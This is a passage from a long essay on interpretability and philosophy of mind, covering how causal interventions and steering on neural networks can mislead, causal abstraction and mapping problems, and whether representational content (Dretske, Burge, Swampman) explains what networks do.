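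The experiment shows that the model did not need this particular representation to keep writing Spanish. The model must still have used information about the passage's language, or it could not have continued in Spanish. The researchers changed only one direction, and only while the model processed the question, so the passage itself still contained plenty of evidence that it was in Spanish. A null result from changing a direction therefore does not show that the model makes no use of the information that direction carries.

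Another reason to be cautious about the positive results is that the researchers chose the word directions for their average effect on the model's output. It is therefore not surprising that changing "Spanish" to "French" changed the language name in the output. The spider case is stronger evidence, because the model was never about to output "spider" and the change affected a different word.

### When a successful intervention misleads

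Suppose that in every natural state of a network, the activations of two units lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle. If a researcher patches the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle because its distance from zero is √2, or about 1.41. The patch has produced a combination of values that never occurs naturally, although each value is normal by itself.

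Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, generalise this example to most shapes that a set of natural states could have. They also found that three common methods, including patching along an average direction, push the activations of real models outside their natural range. This need not matter. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, and the intervention adds an unnatural part v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's result is unchanged.

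An unnatural state can also activate a route through the network that no ordinary input would. Take the two units that both copy x, and let the output be

2h1 + 2·max(0, h2 − h1)

In ordinary use the units are equal, so the second term is always 0 and the output is 2h1. Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in the value h2 has when x is 3. The second term becomes 4 and the output becomes 6, the same output the network would give if x were 3. She could easily conclude that h2 normally carries x to the output, even though its term contributes nothing in ordinary use.

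This output is always twice the larger of h1 and h2. So someone who could only set the two units and look at the output could not distinguish this network from one that really compares two equal copies and doubles the larger. She would have to look at the steps in between.

Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. They also warn of "dormant" changes, which don't show up in the researcher's test but would alter the network's behaviour in other circumstances. For example, an intervention that makes a model write cheerfully about the weather might also make it give worse medical advice, and nobody would notice if all the test prompts were about the weather.

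### How often hidden pathways matter

In an ordinary network, it is hard to know whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four existing language models. These pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but they could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. After each intervention, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the result changed.

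One task was to complete sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used training to search for a direction that gives the expected answer when patched. In models with the more easily detected kinds of added pathway, these pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers in 81–100% of the successful cases. Because the search rewards only the expected answer, it does not favor the route that the model normally uses.

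On this task, two common measures of how far patched activations are from natural ones did worse than chance at picking out the successes that depended on an added pathway. Liu and Chen had more success with a different test. They ran the model again while keeping each unit in the later layers within the range it has when the model naturally gives the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This worked well when the added pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, as with the state (1, 1).

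Liu and Chen designed the pathways to respond to interventions, so these figures don't show how common the problem is. When they applied their check to ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successes seemed to depend on units outside their usual range. They found possible cases in Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model, on a task about matching verbs to singular and plural nouns. When they prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the answer, about 30% of the successes on this task depended on unusual activity. The check can miss unusual combinations, so the true figures could be higher. Still, the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are a reason not to dismiss every successful intervention as an artefact.

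### Other features that move with the target

An intervention can also mislead without using a hidden pathway, by changing something besides its target. Suppose a researcher finds a "cheerfulness" direction by subtracting the average activations for gloomy texts from those for cheerful ones. If the cheerful texts also contain more exclamation marks, the direction will partly represent exclamation marks. When she steers along it and the model's writing becomes livelier, she can't tell whether the change came from the part that represents cheerfulness or the part that represents exclamation marks.

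Steering by the same amount in a random direction is a useful control, but it only rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. To separate cheerfulness from exclamation marks, the researcher has to use texts in which the two don't go together, or hold one fixed while changing the other. Gurnee and colleagues took the second approach by keeping the word directions at their original values.

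The surprise result in Llama may also have this problem. Surprising tokens are often rare words or the start of a new topic, so a direction based on averages could partly represent rarity or a change of topic. The experiment with added tokens has the same weakness, because the less expected tokens will often be rarer. A better test would use the same word in different contexts. "Haggis" is not very surprising after "Scotland's national dish is", but it is after "She parked her". If researchers built the surprise direction from pairs like this and steering along it still raised the entropy of the next prediction, the rarity of the words could not explain the effect.

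## Whether a network's high-level variables are causes

Suppose researchers have good evidence that a network's output depends on whether two items in its input are the same. Whether the items are the same is a high-level variable, a quantity computed from many activations and used in a simplified description of the network. One could still object that this variable causes nothing, because the weights and activations already determine the output. Someone who knew them all could calculate the output without considering whether the items were the same.

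This is Kim's exclusion argument again, and two of its premises are easier to defend for networks than for brains. Completeness is an empirical claim about the nervous system, but engineers design networks so that the numbers determine the output. A high-level variable is defined as a function of the activations, so it supervenes on them. If the exclusion principle is true, then no high-level variable in any network causes anything.

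Bennett's reply also applies to networks. The activations guarantee the value of the variable, so the two are not independent causes, as two assassins shooting the same victim would be. But the activations also guarantee the value of every other quantity that can be computed from them, including useless ones such as the sum of every seventh activation. We still need a way to tell which of these quantities make a difference to the output.

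### Two ways to make five

Let h1 and h2 be the activations of two units, and let S = h1 + h2. One network computes its output as 3S, and another computes it as 3h1 + h2. A researcher can set S to 5 in many ways, including these two:

| Activations (h1, h2) | S | Output if it is 3S | Output if it is 3h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 15 | 9 |

In the first network, setting S to 5 has a definite effect, because the output is 15 however the researcher divides the 5 between the units. The second network's output is 3S − 2h2, since h1 = S − h2, so setting S to 5 has no definite effect there unless the researcher also specifies h2.

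The exclusion argument leads to the same conclusion about both networks, because in each the two activations are already sufficient for the output. But the networks differ in a way that matters for controlling them. As in List and Menzies's pigeon example, whether the higher-level property makes a difference depends on the details of the case.

Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described a medical version of the problem in "Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations" (2004). Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. They assumed that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Two patients could each lower their total from 240 to 200, one by losing 40 points of LDL and the other by losing 40 points of HDL. The first patient's risk would fall and the second's would rise, so lowering total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect on heart disease risk. Later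 research has cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects anyone, but the point holds as long as the two kinds have different effects.

This ambiguity is easy to miss. If every input to the second network gave the two units equal activations, the output would always be 2S, and S would predict it perfectly. Patching both units from one input to another would never reveal the ambiguity. Only a setting that no input produces, such as (5, 0), would show that the sum alone doesn't determine the output. Whether a variable has a definite effect therefore depends partly on which ways of setting it we count.

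### Intervening and summarising

The theory of causal abstraction turns this idea into a general requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They start with a detailed model L, such as the network, and a simpler model H, such as an algorithm with a few variables. A rule τ summarises each state of L as a state of H, and a rule ω matches each intervention i on L with an intervention on H. H is then an abstraction of L if, for every intervention in the chosen set,

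τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and summarise the result. On the right, we make the matching intervention on the simpler model and run that. The two results must be the same.

If we set the units to (2, 3) in the network whose output is 3S, the summary S is 5 and the output is 15. If we set S to 5 in the simpler model "output = 3S", we also get 15. No simpler model of this kind works for the other network, because the model's rule would have to turn an S of 5 into both 15 and 9.

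Someone who thinks that only activations *produce* outputs can accept all of this. No experiment could show S acting without the units, just as none could show a belief acting without its neural realiser. But researchers can use causal abstraction to discover that "S causes the output" describes one network well and another badly. Someone who uses an exclusion argument to reject both descriptions overlooks this difference.

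### The same relation twice

In 1983, the psychologist David Premack introduced a test of abstract thinking in which the subject sees two pairs of items and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B, because both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, because neither pair matches. It is no for A, B, C, C, because only the second pair matches. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, people and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons and some other primates have not. Some researchers thought that success required explicit symbols, and that neural networks could not learn to do the task with items they had never seen.

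The obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Let B1 be whether the first two items are the same.
2. Let B2 be whether the last two items are the same.
3. Answer yes if B1 and B2 have the same value.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that implements this algorithm, and a slightly adapted version of it shows how. Each item x1 to x4 is either 0 or 1. Four units compute

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
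h3 = max(0, x3 − x4), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

If the first two items are the same, h1 and h2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1 and the other is 0. The later layers use only the sums d1 = h1 + h2 and d2 = h3 + h4, and compute

output = |d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2)

The answer is yes if the result is zero or less. The result is 0 when both pairs match and −1.98 when neither does, so the answer is yes in both cases. When only one pair matches, the result is 0.01, so the answer is no.

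The variable B2 corresponds to the units h3 and h4. It can take the value "different" as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both have the same effect because the later layers use only the sum. So B2 is like S in the first network. But the match holds only for activations that inputs can produce. Suppose the first pair differs and a researcher sets h3 to 300 and h4 to 0. The last pair still counts as different, so the algorithm outputs yes, but the result is 299 − 297.99 = 1.01 and the network outputs no.

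### Why the variable appears only after a rotation

In networks that learn from examples, a variable rarely has units to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the difficulty with a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs, x1 and x2, are 1. Its two units compute, to two decimal places,

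h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2
h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and it outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. This works, because the sum is 1.88 for the inputs (1, 1) and at most 1.28 for any others.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h1 carries x1. She runs the network on (0, 1) and patches in the value h1 has for (1, 1), which is 0.60. If her guess were right, the network would now behave as though both inputs were 1. But h2 is still 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the output is "false".

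She would do better with weighted combinations of the units. Apart from rounding, 0.94h1 + 0.34h2 equals x1, and −0.34h1 + 0.94h2 equals x2. If she sets the first combination to 1 and leaves the second alone, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts. Using these combinations amounts to turning the axes of a graph of h1 and h2 by 20 degrees. The network already encoded both variables, but along directions that don't coincide with single units.

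Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the equality task, using lists of random numbers as the items, until it was perfectly accurate even on new ones. Without changing the network further, they searched for the rotation that made it match the algorithm best. They scored each rotation by moving part of the rotated activations from one input to another. For example, if the main input is A, A, B, C, the answer is no. They replace the part of its rotated activations that supposedly carries B2 with the same part from a second input, D, E, F, F. In the algorithm, B1 and B2 are now both "same", so the answer should change to yes. The score is the proportion of such exchanges in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. Guessing would score about 0.5. As Méloux and colleagues explain in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that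 interventions have the same effects in the network and the algorithm.

With 16 units in each layer and eight rotated dimensions for each variable, the score in the first layer was 1.00. Without a rotation, the best match found by searching through groups of units scored 0.60, and the groups closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. These are the best results from three runs, on the same data used to find the rotation. The score for the rotated variables fell to 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third. An alternative algorithm that stored the identity of the first item and did everything else in one step scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer.

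They also checked whether the variable they had found was really sameness. A part of the network that merely stored both items would pass the same test, because replacing both items also replaces the relation between them. So they tried to find a part of the representation of "the first two items are the same" that carried the first item. The best score was about 0.5, which suggests that the network had discarded the items and kept the relation.

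The same check had a different result for a language model that determined whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". A variable for whether one word implied the other scored 1.00, but Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split its representation into separate representations of the two words, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. At that stage the model apparently represented the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them. So a perfect score alone does not show that the network has computed the variable.

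The equality network gives good reason to call a high-level variable causally relevant. Its answer depends on whether the first pair of items matches, and hardly at all on which items they are. In Yablo's terms, whether the pair matches is more proportional to the answer than the exact activations are.

### If the mapping can be anything

Rotations are only one way of matching activations with variables, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit on the mapping, any network matches any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

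1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as strings of text do.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable its own and leave one spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The proof works roughly as follows. By the second assumption, the activations always contain enough information to identify the input, so a complicated mapping can recover any variable in the algorithm from them, even one that the network never uses. Patching that variable then usually creates a combination of values that no input produces, which the mapping has to translate back into activations. Because nothing restricts this translation, the mapping can use activations that lead to the output the algorithm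 predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations always exist.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made similar objections to the idea that brains are computers. If implementing a program requires only that a system's states correspond to the program's states, then a rock or a wall implements nearly every program. David Chalmers replied that the correspondence must also hold for what would happen in other circumstances, and that each part of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the system. Sutter and colleagues' result is harder to answer because their mappings meet both conditions.

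Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the problem with a circuit for the equality task that has two inner parts, D1 and D2. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. D2 computes the final answer from all four items in one step, and the output copies D2. By any ordinary test D1 is causally idle, since changing it does not change the output.

Now define B1 as D1, and B2 as whether D1 and D2 have the same value. Whenever the circuit runs normally, B2 correctly indicates whether the last pair matches. Suppose both pairs match, and we want to change B1 to "different" while keeping B2 at "same". We have to change D1, and then change D2 as well so that the two still agree. The output therefore changes to "no", as the three-step algorithm predicts. Under this description, the circuit implements the algorithm, and a part that was idle counts as a cause.

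Woodward's rule that a change to a variable should affect the output only by way of that variable can't by itself exclude the trick with D2 and allow the rotation in the earlier example. The trick seems to break the rule because D2 affects the output without going through D1, but the rotation also changes two units that each affect the output. Defenders of the new description can say that the intervention satisfies the rule in terms of B1 and B2, just as the rotation does in terms of the rotated directions. To treat the two cases differently, we need some other reason to prefer one set of variables.

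### How much a complicated mapping can do in practice

Proving that a mapping exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of mapping: groups of single units, rotations, and a separate neural network that can run backwards as well as forwards. They measured the scores on new data. With rotations, the scores fell sharply in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer network as the mapping, the scores were almost perfect in every layer.

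The low scores in later layers had seemed to show where the network keeps the two relations. A natural explanation for those scores is that the network has already combined the relations into an answer by the third layer. If so, the more powerful mapping makes two variables look like separate causes after the network has stopped using them separately. The most complex mapping also scored over 80% on an equality network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

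Sutter and colleagues also tested language models, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". In their algorithm, a single variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learned the task. With a complex mapping, models of every size scored 100% before any training. For the largest model, an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training they examined, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

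The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, while these experiments include models that can't. If a model that can't do a task matches an algorithm for it perfectly, the mapping must be supplying much of the algorithm.

However, the algorithm that stores the first item of the equality task scored only about 50%, even with the complex mapping. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000 samples, so the activations probably still contained the information about the first item. With only 1,000 training examples, the mapping scored over 99% on those examples, but with the full set it never got above 55%. They conclude that the mapping probably lacked the capacity to fit such a complicated function. The "any algorithm" claim therefore holds in theory, but in practice some algorithms are much harder to map onto a network than others.

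### Which mappings to allow

The most common limit is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, because the next layer can read a direction in one step, as with linear probes. The evidence from Pythia also gives this limit some support. For the largest model, the score with linear mappings rose as the model learned the task, while the score with the most complex mapping was high throughout.

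But a network can also use information stored in a non-linear form. Small networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's position in the size of the activations, and language models seem to represent the days of the week around a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that was causally relevant only in a non-linear form. That may be partly because researchers have mostly looked for linear ones. Sutter and colleagues leaned towards linear mappings in the Pythia case but admitted that they could not formally justify this. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may have performed part of the task themselves.

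Li and colleagues propose a more flexible rule in which the researcher chooses a class of simple functions in advance. The class could consist of single units, linear functions or small networks with a fixed number of units. They argue that we learn little about the network when an extremely complex mapping succeeds. Choosing in advance prevents a researcher from making the mapping more complex until it works, but she still has to decide how simple the class should be. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, and some suggested measuring a probe's complexity alongside its accuracy. Measuring both shows the trade-off between them but doesn't settle which balance reveals the real variables.

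Another approach is to try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched for rotations in equality networks with random weights. In small networks the scores stayed at chance, so a rotation alone could not have produced the trained network's score of 1.00. But the scores rose when the layers were many times wider than the input, because a large random network contains so many directions that some of them will do roughly what the algorithm requires. Allowing only rotations is therefore a strict limit only in small networks, and a fair comparison needs an untrained network of the same size.

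Geiger, Harding and Icard place most weight on generalisation. In their view, a mapping is explanatory if it continues to work for inputs not used to find it, because this suggests that the network itself processes the new inputs the same way as the old ones. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. When they tested the largest Pythia model with names not used to fit the mapping, even complex mappings failed on the untrained model, while on the trained model the complex mapping was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

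It matters a lot how different the new inputs are. The 100% scores on untrained models were also for new sentences, but those sentences reused the same names. The score of over 80% on the random equality network was for new random items. Testing a mapping on new examples of the same kind is too easy, and nobody has a general rule for how different the examples should be.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, on their view, a network implements an algorithm under any mapping, since even a contrived mapping gives us a way to control the output. They add that many such claims explain little, and that which mappings explain well depends partly on what we want to predict. This may be acceptable as an account of implementation, but as an account of causes it counts too many variables as causes. In the circuit with the unused part, D1 contributes nothing to the answer, whatever anyone hopes to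 predict. If a definition makes D1 a cause because the intervention on D1 also changes D2, that is a reason to restrict the definition, even though nobody has yet found a restriction that excludes all such cases and keeps every variable that networks really use.

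## Whether content explains what a network does

Suppose researchers agreed about which variables in a network are causes. They could still disagree about whether it matters what those variables represent.

Suppose engineers on Earth train a language model on recipes, shopping lists and household advice, many of which mention aluminium. Engineers on the planet with twalum, which people there also call "aluminium", train a model of the same design. By coincidence, the two sets of texts match letter for letter, and they contain no chemistry. If the engineers also use the same starting weights and present the texts in the same order, training is the same calculation in both places, so the two networks end up with identical weights and give the same output for every input.

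The contents of their states may not differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph is of Judy because she, and not Trudy, played the right part in producing it. Aluminium similarly played a part in producing the texts that shaped the Earth network, but the network never came into contact with the metal itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge's conditions for representing a kind such as water include having been in contact with it, having learned about it by communicating with others, and having theorised about it. Only the second seems likely to apply here, and adjusting weights to fit a text may not count as communication.

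If the contents do differ, training history is a content-fixing fact, and we can ask whether the difference explains anything.

### Content as a label

One answer is that only the vehicle of a representation has causal effects, not its content. The weights and activations determine the output, and "about aluminium" is a label that an interpreter adds for convenience. Lalor quotes Dretske's 1990 description of the same worry about people, which is that a state's being a belief or desire is as irrelevant to what it causes as a brick's having been made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window.

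Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, discusses a related view of Frances Egan's, that in computational theories of the mind the mathematics provides the explanation and content is only a gloss. He replies that cognitive scientists mostly want to explain behaviour towards particular things. Suppose a unit in someone's brain is active when her acquaintance John is around, and helps cause her to say "Hi, John" and to hand him something he had asked to borrow. A list of sounds and arm movements would not show that both actions are directed at John.

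This is a good reason to keep the label. If a direction is active for texts about foil, pans and drinks cans, and affects both recycling advice and recipes, calling it the "aluminium" direction makes it easier to understand. But researchers on the other planet would use the same word for the same direction, and it would help them just as much. Rupert thinks that cases from distant possible worlds are irrelevant to scientific explanation, because X can explain Y even if X and Y are not connected in every possible world. He is right about that, but the twin networks are meant to show only that the output stays the same when the weights are held fixed and what the training texts were about varies.

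### Dretske's structuring causes

Dretske's own theory gives content a different role, using a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off a process, while a structuring cause explains why that trigger has the effect it has. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) uses the example of a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is whatever somebody did to connect the thermostat to the heater and not to the washing machine.

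Dretske held that learning connects brain states to movements in a similar way. In Rupert's example, an animal or person on a farm has a brain state v that occurs when a cow is present, and sometimes when a horse is. On Dretske's definition, v indicates i only if i is certain to be the case when v occurs:

P(i | v) = 1

So v indicates only that there is a cow or a horse or anything else that sets it off. Suppose that v leads the learner to fetch a milking stool, and that this goes well because the animal is a cow. The success strengthens the connection between v and fetching the stool. According to Dretske, v thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, and so comes to represent them. If a horse later sets off v, v misrepresents the horse as a cow.

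On each later occasion, neural events trigger the walk across the barn. But v leads the learner to a milking stool rather than a saddle because v occurred in the presence of cows while the learner was being rewarded. Dretske thought that a fact about meaning could in this way help to explain behaviour without triggering it.

### Ludwig's and Kim's objections

Ludwig's most serious objection is about timing. On Dretske's theory, v represents cows only once it has come to cause a movement because it indicated cows. By then the connection already exists, so v's representing cows can't explain how the connection arose. Writing C for the internal state, M for the movement and F for what C indicated, Ludwig puts the definition into the explanation:

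1. C represents F if and only if C causes some movement because C indicated F.
2. Dretske says that C causes M because C represents F.
3. So C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

The part in brackets states that one thing explains another. C causes M because C indicated F, and the fact that this is an explanation explains nothing further.

Dretske could drop the bracketed explanation and say that a state represents whatever it indicated in the past. Content would then exist early enough to affect the wiring. But almost anything that lasts has indicated something, so almost everything would have content. In reply to an earlier version of the objection, Dretske said that content is still relevant because it points to the explanatory facts. Ludwig answers that we might as well cite those facts directly.

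He also objects that a belief has no standard effect. Someone who believes you have insulted him might do nothing, insult you back, or start planning your downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. If the belief got its content by being connected to one kind of movement, that content doesn't help explain the others. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), critics widely complained that Dretske had explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not what content does each time someone acts.

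Kim's objection comes from his exclusion principle. He wrote in 1991, in a passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2*, that there can be "at most one complete and independent causal explanation" of any single event. Dretske seems to avoid the principle because he explains why v causes the arm to move, while a neurologist explains why the arm moved. But the connection between v and the movement also has a neural history, in which each reward changed certain cells, so a neural explanation still competes with Dretske's over what happened during learning. Ludwig, who credits Kim with the general argument, points out that neural structuring causes are just as available as neural triggering causes.

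This is no more convincing than the exclusion principle, which Bennett and Block gave good reasons to doubt. Twin cases are a bigger problem for Dretske's account. If the other planet had animals that looked and behaved exactly like cows but belonged to a different species, a learner there would have acquired the same connection between the same brain state and the same stool.

### Is gradient descent the right kind of learning?

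Engineers train networks by gradient descent. For each example, a program calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Take a single weight w that connects a unit's activation h to an output wh, and let y be the correct output. If the error is ½(y − wh)², each step changes w by

η(y − wh)h

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose h is 1 whenever a text mentions foil, the correct output for those texts is 1, w starts at 0 and η is 0.5. After three steps, w has gone from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the correct output had been −1 as often as 1 and the steps were small, they would mostly have cancelled out and w would have stayed near 0.

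So h now produces a certain output because the two occurred together during training. That past pairing looks like a structuring cause, and it is easier to test than anything in the farm example, because engineers can retrain the network on texts in which h and that output do not occur together.

Rupert, who adapts Dretske's ideas, explicitly allows for learning of this kind. On his view, a state that merely detects something becomes a mental representation if it belongs to a system whose parts together account for intelligent behaviour, helps to guide behaviour towards the thing it detects, and got this role through a distinctively cognitive process. One of his examples of such a process is backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the changes to the weights in a network with many layers. His list of intelligent behaviour starts with language use, so a language model is at least a candidate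 for having mental representations.

Gradient descent also weakens one of Ludwig's objections. He considered the reply that learning gives a state a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the person's other states. Simple reinforcement of one movement could not do this, and he doubted that there was any coherent substitute. Backpropagation seems to be a coherent substitute, since it adjusts the same weights to suit many contexts at once. A "spider" state can therefore lead to "8" when the question is about legs and to another word when the question is about webs. But backpropagation doesn't help with the timing objection. At every step, the pattern in the training data explains the change to the weights, and on Dretske's definition content comes afterwards.

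Another difficulty is that the learner on the farm succeeds because there is a cow in front of her, whereas a language model, at least in the first and longest part of its training, is closer to someone copying out a text. The correct output is the next word that somebody wrote. The formula contains h, y and w, but neither metal. Ludwig similarly worried that, in animals, whether a stimulus reinforces a connection depends on what reaches the body, regardless of its source.

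One could conclude that the network's state represents the word "aluminium" and not the metal, in which case the twin networks have the same content after all. A defender of Dretske could reply that people wrote those words because of what aluminium is like, so the metal also helps explain the weights, though less directly. Both the words and the metal are causes of the weights, and Dretske's appeal to what a state indicated doesn't by itself tell us which of these causes the state represents.

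### Identical weights by chance

Suppose a computer fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the weights of the Earth network exactly. If the network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of a match is 1 in 2 to the power of 16 billion. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similarly improbable case, in which Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp produced Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself.

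Millikan (1996), in *On Swampkinds*, points out that Swampman lacks two kinds of history. He has never learned anything, which interested Davidson, and he has no evolutionary ancestors, which interests Millikan more. A trained network has something like a history of learning but no evolutionary history, and the random file has neither. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the requirement that a structure's continued presence result from a process that gives it a function. Unlike the random file, an ordinary copy of a trained network plausibly meets this requirement, because training determined the values of the copied numbers.

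Dretske has to say that nothing in the random network represents anything. Many philosophers find the same verdict about Swampman unbelievable. In an informal survey reported in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, the author's colleagues gave this as their most important reason for rejecting theories that base content on this sort of history. Ludwig imagines someone who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would readily explain what he did by his reasons, especially if we discovered that we were that person.

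We can make the point with networks without relying on such intuitions. If swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions changes the trained network's answer from "8" to "6", it does the same in the random network. So if content explains the results of interventions like this, that content can't require a training history.

But we can explain why the trained network's weights give sensible answers, whereas the random network's weights do so by luck. Richmond, in *What really lives in the swamp*, argues that Swampman is more useful as an illustration than as a counterexample, and the random network illustrates what Dretske's theory is good for. Training history explains how a network came to be organised as it is, but makes no difference to how the network runs once it is organised that way.

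### Burge's distinction applied to networks

Another answer extends to networks a distinction that Burge drew for minds, between a content and the facts that fix it. He has not endorsed this extension. On this view, the people who wrote about their pans help to determine what a state of the Earth network represents, but the state itself occurs in the network and affects the output now. So the fact that training ended long ago is no reason to think that the state's content has no causal role.

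This is correct, but as with the vending machine, it removes only one reason for doubt. The twin networks have the same weights but different histories, and their outputs match no matter how recent the training was.

In the human case, Burge had a further defence. He denied that a thought is a brain event, partly because we have no way to pick out the same event without mentioning what the thought is about. In a network, researchers can often pick out a representation without saying what it represents, by specifying a direction as a list of numbers, and then follow its effects through the later layers. In this respect, a network's representation of aluminium is more like Davidson's sunburn, which can be described as a state of the skin without mentioning the sun.

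Burge could still ask whether any successful explanation of networks needs content that depends on the environment. The most promising candidate is an explanation of why a network's answers are true. The Earth network gives good advice about aluminium foil because the people who wrote its training texts had used aluminium foil. If someone installed the other network in an Earth kitchen, it would give the same advice, but the advice would be good only because twalum happens to behave like aluminium in an oven. This is a real difference that the networks' activations alone don't reveal, but who wrote the texts, and about what, already explains it. Saying that the networks' states also have different contents seems to add little.

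### Why Burge might say that neither network represents anything

Burge uses a stricter notion of representation than Dretske. His book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) distinguishes perception from the mere registration of information, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the distinction. For Burge, describing a thermostat or a plant as sometimes accurate and sometimes inaccurate "gains no empirical traction", because we can explain everything it does without that description. He counts a state as perceptual only if scientists need conditions of accuracy to explain it.

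Burge takes the mark of perception to be constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same even when the stimulation of the senses changes a lot. We see a plate as round from the side, and a white shirt as white in the shade. The pattern of light on the eye fits many possible scenes, so the visual system has to arrive at one of them, and it can get this wrong. Burge thinks constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are necessary.

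An image-processing network might come close to this standard if it had states that tracked an object's shape through changes of angle and lighting. But Burge also holds that perceptual states belong to the whole animal, which uses them to eat, navigate and find mates. A network that labels photographs does nothing comparable. A text model seems even further from the standard, since it has no senses whose stimulation could vary while the object stayed the same. The reviewer's complaint that Burge's account relies too heavily on vision is a reason to be cautious about how much the account implies for networks.

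Burge recognises other kinds of representation besides perception. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that some of our concepts depend on communication with people who connect us to the environment, and that beliefs in logic and mathematics depend mainly on successfully representing their subject matter. He adds that much of our mental life depends on perception, so he might say that people can learn about aluminium from books only because they can already perceive other things. The interview doesn't settle whether a network with no perception could represent sameness or a number.

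He also rejects Dretske's project of explaining representation by functions. He says the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". An animal might benefit from a system that often detects predators that aren't there, if the running made it stronger. The false alarms would be useful but inaccurate. Similarly, if a language model's training text repeats a popular mistake, gradient descent favours weights that predict the mistake. Low training error is therefore not the same as accuracy about the world, and anyone who bases the standard for accuracy on training has to explain which of the two they mean.

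### Can an internal state be wrong?

Geiger and colleagues set out three conditions for a state to represent something in a given task: the state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. Carrying information can't account for the possibility of misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for things on the right, although her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's.

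Error is easy to define in the three-step algorithm for the equality task. The variable B2 records whether the last two items are the same. If a researcher sets B2 to "different" when both items are smiling faces, the variable is wrong, and the answer will normally be wrong too. The researcher introduced this error, but we also want to know whether a network can make one by itself.

Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and each unit in the earlier equality network now subtracts an extra 0.1, so that

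h3 = max(0, x3 − x4 − 0.1), h4 = max(0, x4 − x3 − 0.1)

and likewise for h1 and h2. Given 0.30, 0.30, 0.50, 0.55, all four units are 0. This is the state the network is in when both pairs match, so it answers yes. The correct answer is no, because 0.50 and 0.55 differ. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents the last pair as the same.

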